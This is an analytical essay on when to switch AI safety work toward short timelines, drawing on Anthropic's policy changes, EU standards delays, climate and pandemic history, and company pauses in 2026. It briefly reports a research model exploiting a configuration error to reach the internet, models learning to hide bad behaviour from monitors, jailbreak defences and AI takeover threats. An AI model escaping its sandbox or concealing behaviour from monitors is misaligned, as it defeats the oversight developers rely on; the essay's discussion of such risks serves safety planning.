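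Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, so reaching one didn't persuade other companies or governments to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And the higher levels might require security that no company could achieve alone. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would determine how fast AI development moved.

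Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a more candid account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He writes that staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the higher thresholds, because crossing one would have obliged Anthropic to slow down or stop. He doesn't think this led the company to make any unreasonable decisions. He is defending his own work, but the admission is unflattering to his employer, so it is fairly credible. It also shows how a safety rule can make evidence less reliable, because the people measuring the danger would bear the consequences of finding it.

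Many critics accept that Anthropic's old promise was unworkable but object to how the company used it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Hubinger telling a sceptic in 2023 that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy drew clear lines, and that he never claimed the company couldn't move them. Other critics say that people chose careers because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of this. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke its word but was right to admit this before it had to act on the promise.

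Anthropic's promise to pause always had exceptions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the first version of the policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and that the second extended this to cases where a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They disliked the third version at first but warmed to it, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and they value the new risk reports. They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and reporting that the risk is too high will not cause the same alarm if the company releases the model anyway.

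Immature measurement is only part of the explanation. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show that one of its models was safe enough for level 2, so it applied the level 3 safeguards without proof that the model needed them. It could have treated the higher levels the same way and stopped whenever it couldn't show that the risk was low. It chose not to because stopping would have cost far more than adding filters, and because it expected its rivals to continue.

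Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic slowed down. It delayed the training of its next model and, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, has paused the general release of new frontier models and moved technical staff to safety and security projects. Amodei called the delays costly and said no incident had caused them. Mowshowitz had written that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. Six weeks may be too short to count, but the company has shown that it can pause without a rule requiring it to, though it also decides when to resume.

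### Europe's missing standards

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets a loan. The duties are general. A system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, but the Act doesn't give a figure. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to supply the details, and a company that follows their standards can presume it complies with the Act.

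The European Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and expected them by April 2025, but the two bodies missed that date. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing them, citing the missing standards, and an amendment took effect days before the deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

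The missing standards were only one of the obstacles. Companies had lobbied for a delay, and several governments were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies could have complied without standards, though they would have had to guess what regulators would accept.

Legislators avoided writing an immature method into the Act by leaving the details to the standards bodies. But people who lose a job or a loan because of a faulty system go without the Act's protection for at least another 16 months. Keeping the old date could have pushed the standards bodies to approve poor standards that companies would then have followed for years. The delay is defensible for ordinary harms like these, but it would be much harder to defend for transformative AI, because someone who expects that technology by 2029 can't rely on a process that takes more than four years from request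 to enforcement.

The EU moved faster on the most powerful general-purpose models. Outside experts wrote a code of practice in under a year, and developers can follow it until standards exist. Williams and Freund note that its chapter on safety and security spells out what the Act requires of these developers. The code may also contain mistakes, but replacing it is much easier than amending the Act.

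### Tests that stopped giving answers

Company policies and the laws modelled on them depend on tests of what AI models can do. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe two ways for a developer to argue that people can't misuse its model to cause severe harm. One is that the model fails tests of dangerous abilities, so it isn't capable of helping them. This argument no longer works once models start passing the tests. The other is that experts have tried and failed to get past the model's safeguards.

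Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can't argue that the risk is low. But passing doesn't prove that the risk is high, because a model can answer questions about viruses without being much help in a laboratory. For example, if 95% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones pass a test, the likelihood ratio of a pass is only 1.06, and a regulator learns almost nothing from the result.

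Better evidence takes too long to gather, because developers release more powerful models before large laboratory trials finish. Anthropic supported one such trial, but the results were also ambiguous.

Designers later rejected the thresholds they had set for other tests. In 2023, Anthropic would have classed a model as level 3 if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. A year later, the company decided that this ability didn't call for level 3 safeguards and made the threshold a prompt for more testing. Some of Anthropic's early tests may also have understated what models could do, because they didn't let the models reason step by step or try several times.

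A third threshold covered models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic may have been correcting a bad test, and it did publish a report on the model's sabotage risk, although the policy hadn't required one. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a bad threshold or raising it because its models are about to cross it.

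The laws passed so far mostly don't name particular tests. As Anthropic points out, California, New York and the EU require developers to publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. A flawed test therefore doesn't become a legal requirement, but companies choose their own tests and largely assess the results themselves.

### Reasons to start anyway

Waiting for a mature technique has a drawback, because some weaknesses appear only in use. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) are much stronger than they would have been without the policy. Researchers invented the filters, but other staff had to run them cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partner companies used the filters too. Anthropic would have learned little of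 this from a laboratory experiment. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth all the effort.

In his account, the jailbreak goal was ambitious but achievable, and people worked hard to meet it, while Level 4 was so daunting and abstract that the urgency disappeared. This suggests that an early commitment works better when it names a task people can start right away.

Version 3.0 applies the lesson through a public list of goals. One goal was to build an in-house method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. That is encouraging, although Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

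People can also revise early rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached its ninth version in July, less than three years after the first. But the critics dislike this ease of revision, since a rule that a company can rewrite at any time does little to restrain it. One compromise is to fix the aim and the deadline but leave the method open. For example, a law could require an independent assessment of biological risk every six months and let an expert body change the tests without a new vote.

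### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

Shah and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe the company's plan for making very capable AI safe. They had to choose between methods that might offer strong theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time, and rougher methods that would be ready sooner. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, one that developers could put in place quickly whenever it became necessary. They therefore concentrate on safeguards that fit easily into the way companies train models today.

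The plan has two lines of defence. Developers first try to train the model to behave well, using AI to help people check work too difficult for them to judge alone. In case that fails, they treat the model as if it might be working against them, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

This approach depends on AI abilities growing without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort behind them. If growth is that steady, developers can test each safeguard on one generation of models before the next one needs it. Shah and colleagues think they would probably be unprepared for some serious problem if a model made a huge leap in a single step. They also leave the new risks of superintelligence for later work.

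The discount for late results also applies when choosing between a rough method now and a strong one later. Suppose a rough method is ready today and removes 30% of the risk, while a strong one takes ten years and removes 80%. Ord's figures give about a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives before the strong method is ready, so that method would remove 48% of the risk on average. But if it has only an even chance of working, the average falls to 24%, which is less than the rough method removes.

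A large field can work on both, which is another reason to divide the labour as Ord suggests. The anytime approach also separates preparing a safeguard from deciding to use it. A monitoring system that is ready to switch on, like a bill drafted early, reduces the harm from a late pivot. If timelines are long, the main drawback is that safeguards built for today's training methods may not suit later ones.

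### Deciding whether to use a technique

Someone deciding whether to use an immature technique can ask three questions:

- **How hard would it be to stop using it?** A company can switch off a filter in a day, but it may take years to change a law.
- **Would anyone notice if it failed?** A filter that blocks harmless questions brings complaints, but one that misses a dangerous request may bring none until somebody is hurt. Some uses make failures harder to see. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers train a model to satisfy its monitor, the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.
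- **What would people do with the time and money otherwise?** Anthropic's level 3 security work put a lot of effort into limiting how fast data could leave its network, so that thieves couldn't easily copy a model. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many smaller improvements.

If a technique could fail without anyone noticing, nobody should rely on it alone, however easy it is to withdraw. If it is also hard to withdraw, it shouldn't be written into law yet. A technique is usually worth trying if people would notice it failing and could easily withdraw it, unless it takes people away from something better.

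One of Anthropic's newest safeguards is a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on future models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Anthropic can drop the rule at any time, and a two-week delay displaces little work. But if 14 days is too short to find a dangerous flaw, the research will begin just as it would if the model were safe. The rule is therefore worth having as one safeguard among several. Before a legislature imposes the same wait on every company, it should find out how long testers take to discover serious flaws in new models, and give a regulator the power to change the length of the wait.

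## What climate and pandemic campaigns show about timing

Nobody can yet say which AI safety groups have switched too early or too late, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. Climate campaigners and public health officials have been making similar decisions for decades, and some of their errors are clear in hindsight.

### Early warnings and late action on the climate

In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Later research has narrowed that range without overturning it. Governments signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992, but annual emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half over the next three decades.

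The delay was harmful because warming depends mostly on how much carbon dioxide people have emitted in total. Suppose the world can emit another 400 billion tonnes before it passes some chosen limit, and it emits 40 billion a year. If countries begin steady cuts now, they have 20 years to reach zero. If they first keep emitting at the same rate for five years, they have only ten years left to replace their power stations, vehicles and factories.

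In December 2009 governments met in Copenhagen to negotiate a new climate treaty, and many campaigners and politicians presented the summit as the last chance. Gordon Brown, Britain's prime minister, had said that negotiators had fewer than fifty days to set the course of the next fifty years. The summit produced a short, non-binding accord.

Nearly every country adopted the Paris Agreement six years after the Copenhagen summit, so Copenhagen wasn't the last chance that campaigners had said it was. But the world emitted more than 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in between, so they were right that missing it would do serious harm.

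It is hard to tell whether climate campaigners lost credibility by calling the 2009 Copenhagen summit a "last chance". Fewer Americans worried about climate change in 2010 than in 2008, but the recession had already begun, and a scandal over climate scientists' stolen emails broke weeks before the summit. Millions of people joined climate strikes in 2019, but many of them had been small children in 2009 and may never have heard the earlier warning. A movement can recover from a false alarm partly because its audience changes, but AI campaigners may not have enough time for that.

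### "Twelve years left"

The best-known climate deadline, 12 years to avoid catastrophe, came from the early end of a range. In October 2018 the IPCC, the United Nations' scientific panel on climate change, concluded that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years later, if it continued at the same rate. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes how headlines turned this range into a 12-year deadline.

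They accept that the deadline created urgency, and they point to the school strikes and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. Their objections are about what happens next:

- Politicians may extend a deadline instead of meeting it. They could allow temperatures to pass the limit for a while, or reflect sunlight back into space to cool the planet. Reflecting sunlight doesn't remove any carbon dioxide, so it only borrows time.
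- Declaring an emergency can help justify drastic technology or authoritarian government.
- A single number draws attention away from whether policies are fair or sustainable.
- The message mostly reaches people who are already worried, and it alienates others.
- Climate change mostly does its damage gradually, with no cliff edge on a particular date. If the date passes without an obvious disaster, people may trust climate science less.

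Dierickx (2019) replied in a blog post, *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, that these arguments were fairly conservative, and asked why anyone would work against a temperature target when both the negotiations and the protest movements are built around one. He has a point, because once countries agree on a temperature limit, a rough date follows from how fast they are emitting. But that date is a forecast, and it moves if emissions change.

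Campaigners can also use 2030 more carefully, as the date for a target. The IPCC found that emissions would have to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. Anyone can check whether that cut has been made. If campaigners instead say the planet has until 2030, people will probably think afterward that the prediction was wrong.

Asayama and colleagues do not measure lost trust, so their last objection is a prediction, though a plausible one. The benefits are uncertain too. Britain passed a law requiring net zero emissions by 2050 within two months of the emergency declaration, but the government had already asked its advisers about such a target the previous October.

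In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy set another deadline, writing in *Nature* that the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) marked the end of the three years they had allowed. Emissions fell during the pandemic and then climbed to new records. Most people had other things to worry about when the deadline passed, so we can probably learn little about trust from it. The 2030 deadline will be a better test because far more people have heard of it.

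### The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme

In February 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a flu virus related to the one that had killed about 450,000 Americans in 1918–19. Sencer and Millar (2006) report in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that it had spread to more than 200 recruits. David Sencer directed the CDC, the federal disease control agency, and Donald Millar worked under him.

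*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of a later health secretary, reconstructs what followed. The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a number at the meeting.

Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. Once they slaughtered the roosters, as they did every year, they couldn't start again for several months. The government therefore had about two weeks to order a vaccine, but it could have waited before deciding whether to inject anyone. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, asked what evidence would make them stop and store the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered him.

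Sencer proposed making the vaccine and giving it to everyone as a single plan. He argued in his memo that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness", which amounts to saying that C_late was much larger than C_early. President Gerald Ford announced the programme later that month.

No second outbreak followed, and most specialists thought a pandemic less likely with each passing week. In July Ford asked whether anything had changed. Officials told him, as they had in March, that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that officials can't lower a probability they have only called "unknown". If the advisers had said 10% in March, and had thought that a coming pandemic had an even chance of appearing somewhere by July, they could have told Ford that the probability had fallen to about 5%.

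Politics also made the programme hard to stop. David Mathews, then health secretary, thought no official could tell voters after a pandemic that the government had done nothing because the chance of one was only 2% or 5%. Sencer and Millar say the president's personal involvement made it harder to change course. Then in August a mysterious illness killed people who had attended a convention in Philadelphia. Laboratory tests soon ruled out flu, but the scare helped push through a law that removed the main obstacle by protecting the manufacturers from lawsuits.

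Vaccination began on 1 October. More than 40 million people received the vaccine in under eleven weeks, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Meanwhile, doctors found only one case of swine flu that they couldn't trace directly to pigs. In November, health officials in Minnesota noticed that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. The government suspended the programme on 16 December.

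*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) counted 1,098 people who developed the syndrome that winter, 532 of whom had recently been vaccinated. Some of the vaccinated patients would have developed it anyway. The study put the extra risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 cases. Neustadt and Fineberg give the risk of death as one in two million, which implies about 20 deaths.

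If only lives count, the early vaccination is easier to defend than its reputation suggests. Suppose that in a pandemic, vaccinating 200 million people in advance would save 20,000 more lives than storing the vaccine until a second outbreak, and that the vaccine's side effect would kill about 100 people. Vaccinating in advance then saves lives on average if the chance of a pandemic is above about 0.5%, well below the experts' range. The 20,000 is invented, nobody knew about the side effect in March, and the calculation leaves out money and trust. The stronger criticism is that the programme had no way to respond if the chance fell below 0.5%, as it may have after eight months without a second outbreak.

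### What happened to trust after 1976

The programme damaged the CDC's standing in Washington. Sencer lost his job in February 1977. A year later, when the government proposed a much smaller flu programme, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came "from the same folks who brought us swine flu". Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse the agency of crying wolf over its next proposals for preventing disease.

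Neustadt and Fineberg were much less sure about the general public. They thought the overall effect might even turn out positive, because millions of people may have heard of flu vaccination for the first time, but added that nobody had good information. Historians cited by UPI (2009) later described an enduring public backlash against mass vaccination. They may be right, but their claim rests on historical judgement, not on a survey comparing trust before and after.

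Officials kept some of their influence. In early 1977 another flu strain broke out in a Miami nursing home. After taking advice from a wider group of experts at a public meeting, the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, released stored vaccine for people at high risk. The 1976 vaccine also had an unplanned benefit. According to Scientific American, blood samples from people vaccinated that year showed a strong immune response to the swine flu virus of 2009.

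### The dispute over the 2009 pandemic

On 11 June 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of that virus, a new type of H1N1. It was milder than many people had feared. Later estimates put the deaths in its first year at roughly 150,000 to 575,000, similar to an ordinary flu season, although far more of the dead were under 65. Governments had bought large amounts of vaccine. France ordered 94 million doses and used only a small fraction.

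Critics accused the WHO of changing the rules to produce an emergency. In an article quoted by Inside Story, the Canadian doctors Richard Schabas and Neil Rau wrote that it had dropped the requirements that a pandemic virus be completely new and cause widespread, severe disease. They said a virus that met the new definition but not the old one then appeared. They blamed rigid adherence to existing plans, not a conspiracy with drug companies.

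The WHO answered that severity had never been part of its formal definition and that the disputed wording came from a web page. Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of 1976, led an outside review that reported in 2011. The review found no evidence that companies had influenced the decision, but criticised the WHO for having no consistent way to measure severity.

The declaration was correct about how far the virus would spread, but many people took it as a statement about how deadly the virus would be. Ford's advisers had also treated spread and severity as one question in 1976. Someone warning about AI can make the same mistake by treating the arrival of very capable AI and its danger as a single forecast. If capable AI then arrives and does little harm at first, listeners may dismiss the whole warning.

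### The price of a week in 2020

The early response to COVID-19 shows the opposite error. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and England went into lockdown on 23 March. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, a modelling study, estimates how the date affected deaths in the first wave, up to 1 July:

| Start of England's first lockdown | Estimated deaths | 95% interval |
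|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

In a second model, from *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, acting a week earlier would have saved about 34,000 lives by 1 June and cut confirmed cases by 74%. Acting two weeks earlier would have cut cases by 93%. The two percentages aren't separate evidence, because a 74% cut applied twice gives 93%. Both come from an epidemic in which cases doubled about every three and a half days.

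Acting early might even have shortened the lockdown. In the second model, England could have reached the same low level of infection after 35 days of full lockdown instead of 69. When a threat is real and growing this quickly, an early response can save lives and money and reduce restrictions on people's freedom.

An earlier lockdown might only have postponed some of the deaths in these figures, because according to the first study it could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures also came sooner. Both models also rely on assumptions about how well people would have followed the rules a week earlier, when fewer of them knew anyone who was ill.

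People also changed their behaviour without being told to. *Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change* estimates that closing Spain two weeks earlier would have reduced deaths in the first 50 days from 23,467 to 3,487. If people had instead changed their own behaviour that early, it estimates there would have been 11,430 deaths. Voluntary caution could therefore have prevented about 60% as many deaths as an early closure, although it's unclear what would have made people so cautious so soon.

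American data point to a smaller effect. *Timing of social distancing policies and COVID-19 mortality* compares counties and finds that adopting the rules one day sooner lowered the death rate by about 2%. Over a week that comes to roughly 13%, compared with 47% in the first English model. Part of the gap may come from counties that the virus had barely reached. Acting sooner seems to have saved lives in both countries, but the estimate of 23,000 deaths from a week's delay is not established.

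### Panic and neglect

Governments spend heavily on pandemic preparedness after an outbreak and then let the funding dwindle, a pattern that public health experts call the cycle of panic and neglect. California bought mobile hospitals and ventilators in 2006, when officials feared bird flu. In 2011, short of money, the state stopped paying to maintain them. This saved a few million dollars a year, but the state urgently needed ventilators in 2020.

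The cycle has a psychological cause, since people fear what they have just seen, but it also has a financial one. *Costs and benefits of early response in the Ebola virus disease outbreak* estimates that acting four weeks earlier in Sierra Leone would have halved both the economic costs and the loss of health. It puts the typical saving at about $203 million, of which only $1.8 million would have been spent on treatment. Almost all the rest was the value of work that people would have done if they hadn't died. A health ministry that pays for preparedness out of its own budget therefore sees very little of the benefit.

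The cycle in pandemic funding produces both timing errors. Money arrives just after an outbreak, when governments are in a hurry and may pay for the wrong things. It then runs out before slow work such as training staff and building laboratories has produced results, although the end of one pandemic does little to reduce the chance of another.

AI safety could go through a similar cycle. Funders and politicians might rush into emergency work after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, then lose interest after a quiet year. A quiet year is some evidence for longer timelines, so spending should fall a little, but people who started with a wide range of timelines in mind have no reason to stop.

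### Which lessons carry over to AI

Climate change and pandemics differ from transformative AI in ways that affect the cost of each error:

| | Climate change | Pandemics | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How harm grows | With each tonne emitted | Can double within days | Unknown; gradual or sudden |
| What late action can still achieve | Prevent further warming | Save many lives | Possibly nothing after an AI takeover |
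| Earlier cases to learn from | None on this scale, but decades of data | Several in the past century | None |
| When a false alarm becomes clear | Over decades | Often within a year or two | Perhaps never, if people keep moving the date |

The most useful lesson from 1976 is to separate the decision to prepare from the decision to act. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the government should have ordered the vaccine in March and begun mass vaccination only after a clear trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Similarly, a campaign group can draft an AI law in advance and push for it only after a clear trigger.

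But this works only if people can respond faster than the danger grows. CDC staff had rejected stockpiling because the vaccine took two weeks to give protection, and flu could have spread through a city in that time. Some state officials claimed they could have vaccinated people within two months of a second outbreak, which might still have been too slow. Congress has gone more than four months since the Hugging Face attack without passing a law on catastrophic AI risk. If transformative AI might follow an incident within months, the trigger has to be an earlier event, such as a particular test result, even though this means more false alarms.

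Alexander's unanswered question also applies to AI. Before the director closes her programme, she could write down what would make her reopen it and how likely she currently thinks short timelines are. That would give her an estimate she could later lower, which Ford never had.

Neustadt and Fineberg add that Sencer concentrated on the worst case and gave too little thought to the most likely one, in which no pandemic came and the vaccine had side effects. A group that sees a 20% chance of short timelines should likewise plan in some detail for the 80% chance that timelines are longer, including what it will say to the officials it persuaded.

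Sencer and Millar's main conclusion, that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, applies less well to AI safety. They were defending their own decision, but their argument is reasonable for a programme that cost $137 million. It is also reasonable for drafting a law or monitoring AI systems, which cost little compared with the harm they might prevent. It is much weaker as a reason to close a ten-year research programme that might itself prevent a catastrophe.

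The estimates from 2020 can't be used to calculate the harm from delaying AI policy. Epidemiologists knew roughly how fast the virus was spreading and what share of infected people died. METR can measure how quickly models improve at certain tasks, but nobody knows how that improvement affects the chance of a disaster, or how much passing a law a month earlier would reduce that chance.

AI campaigners also can't count on the second chance that climate negotiators got after Copenhagen. Climate policy was still worth having six years later because every tonne of carbon dioxide avoided helped. If AI did take over, a treaty signed afterwards would be useless. The objection that climate change has no cliff edge may therefore not apply to AI, which could have a real deadline. But the date of that deadline is far less certain than the IPCC's range of 2030 to 2052, so a countdown clock would be even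 harder to justify.

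## Is a late pivot harder to undo than an early one?

A group that switches too late can't get the lost time back, whereas a director who closes a research programme too early may be able to reopen it. This difference is behind a popular argument for leaning towards short timelines:

1. If timelines turn out long, people who switched too early will have time to switch back.
2. If timelines turn out short, people who stayed too long will have no time to switch.
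3. So people who are unsure should lean towards work suited to short timelines.

Delaney calls this "option value", the value of keeping a choice open. He claims only that switching back is the easier switch, and he makes an exception for slow work such as community building. One reader left out the exception, arguing that people should do short-timeline work now and the rest later, because the delay would do little harm if timelines are long.

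### How recoverability changes the threshold

Recoverability is the share of lost value that people can regain once they notice an error. Suppose 100 units of value are at stake whether timelines are short or long, and a team loses 40 of them if it switches too early or 60 if it switches too late. If the team can't regain anything in either case, then under the threshold formula it should switch when the probability of short timelines is above 40/(40 + 60), or 40%.

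| | Loss from switching early | Loss from switching late | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Half the early loss comes back | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| All of the early loss comes back | 0 | 60 | 0% |
| A slowdown in AI development halves the late loss | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| Half of both losses comes back | 20 | 30 | 40% |

The reader's version comes close to assuming that all of the loss from switching too early can be recovered. On that assumption, the threshold for switching is zero, so everyone should switch at the slightest suspicion of short timelines. Delaney's version requires only that a larger share of the loss can be recovered after switching too early than after switching too late, which lowers the threshold but keeps it above zero.

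The director thinks there is a 20% chance that timelines are short. With these losses, she should switch only if she could regain more than 62.5% of what she would lose by switching too early. If she could also count on a slowdown that halved the loss from switching too late, she would need to regain more than 81%.

### What comes back after an early switch

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly AI safety teams or their reputations recover, so any figure is a guess. Growth is the easiest part of recovery to estimate. Many AI safety researchers and funders belong to the effective altruism movement, which has historically grown by 10–25% a year, according to the Forethought note on leverage.

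Suppose a growing community stops recruiting for three years and then resumes at its old pace. It will be 25% smaller than it would otherwise have been if its usual growth is 10% a year, and 49% smaller if it is 25%. While growth continues at that pace, the community stays three years behind. To catch up within ten years of resuming, it would have to grow by 13% a year instead of 10%, or by 34% instead of 25%. It would catch up without extra effort only if growth was going to level off anyway, which is more likely if transformative AI arrives in 2060 than if it arrives in 2038.

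A disbanded team can regroup, as several of MIRI's former agent foundations researchers did. But not every team will, and students who have chosen other subjects are unlikely to come back.

The return of trust is the hardest to predict. It may come when officials change or a later warning proves right, but a campaign group can't control when either happens.

People also have to notice the error before they can start to recover. Suppose a team leader thinks there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years, spread evenly over that period, and plans to return to her old research when the chance of it arriving in the remaining time falls below 25%. If her only evidence is that AI hasn't arrived yet, she will return after two years. If rebuilding the team takes another year, the research restarts three years late.

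One person can usually recover more after a pivot than a whole field can. A researcher who leaves agent foundations for two years can return to colleagues who kept working on it. If they all left too, she has to restart the field. The option-value argument is therefore strongest for the first people who switch and weakens as others follow.

### What comes back after a late switch

The second premise is also too strong, because people who switch late sometimes get another chance. Policy windows reopened within months in 2026, often after an incident. Amodei says two things convinced him to call for slower progress, the attack on Hugging Face and how fast AI had begun to improve since the summer.

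AI systems could also do some of the missing work. According to the Forethought note, once an AI system can do a job, an organisation can run as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for, without recruiting. A group that started late could partly catch up this way. But if AI research is automated by the end of 2027, the note forecasts little time to use these workers before superintelligence arrives, and more time if progress is slower. AI workers would therefore help latecomers least when timelines are short, which is when a late switch does the most harm.

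Companies can give back some time by deliberately slowing down, and two did in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests OpenAI's August decision may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing the release of one of its models because of that model's hacking ability.

| Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
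| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining, the stage that builds a model's basic abilities, of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company used the first pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs continued, but its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. The second pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents attack its defences and fixed the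 flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October.

Anthropic's delay is longer. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of the dozens it had already moved. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to offset part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

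These pauses were long enough to repair software and move staff, but six weeks is much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to work on alignment.

A company pausing alone can't add much more time, because this delays the most advanced AI only until a rival catches up. Mathur reports that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. One company could therefore gain a few months at most, and all the American companies together could gain perhaps 6 to 12. Amodei's longer figure would probably require China's cooperation or a wider American lead.

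Mowshowitz thinks the United States has more room than this suggests, because Chinese developers who caught up might not push far beyond the existing frontier. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

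### How much a slowdown would recover

A slowdown helps people who switched in time as well as those who switched late, so it reduces the harm from switching late by less than one might expect. In the earlier example, a campaign group with three years left had a 28% chance of passing a bill, which fell to 8% if it started 18 months late.

If companies slow down enough to add a year, the late group's chance rises to 22%. A group that had started promptly would then have a 39% chance, so the gap between them shrinks only from 20 percentage points to 17. Adding six weeks narrows the gap by less than half a point. Halving it would take a slowdown of about four years.

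Extra time can help much more when the work has a definite end. Suppose a team needs two years to build a monitoring system and has only 18 months left. Six extra months would let it finish and would eliminate the whole loss. The second premise is therefore weaker for nearly finished engineering projects than for political campaigns that depend on opportunities arising.

In the 100-unit model, a slowdown that reduces the late loss by 15%, as the extra year does for the campaign group, raises the threshold from 40% to 44%. The pauses of 2026 would barely change the threshold. Even a slowdown long enough to halve the late loss raises the threshold only to 43% if the slowdown has a 20% chance of happening.

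Planners can also count a slowdown twice. Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so someone using it can account for a possible slowdown by reducing the estimated loss from switching late. A forecast that already allows for slowdowns puts more probability on later years. Someone using that forecast would need to separate a slowdown's effect on timing from its effect on the loss before reducing the loss as well.

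### MacAskill and Taylor on leverage

So far we have assumed that the stakes are equal in the two kinds of world. In January 2026, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor questioned that assumption in the Forethought note. They asked how much good a person's work would do if a given timeline were the true one, regardless of how likely that timeline is. They call this leverage.

They consider two ways to improve the long-term future:

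- **Reducing the risk of AI takeover.** The benefit is the fall in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover.
- **Improving a future without takeover**, for example by preventing someone from using AI to stage a coup. The benefit is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

They then compare three dates for the full automation of AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, they expect very rapid progress afterwards, in a world where most governments and industries have barely adopted AI. By 2035, AI at least as capable as today's would have had a decade to spread, and institutions would probably have more warning of trouble. If automation happens by 2045, they expect even slower progress afterwards.

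Taylor and MacAskill each guessed four probabilities for each date and multiplied them to estimate how good the future would be without a takeover. Each probability is conditional on having avoided the earlier problems in the list. Each cell shows Taylor's figure first, then MacAskill's.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
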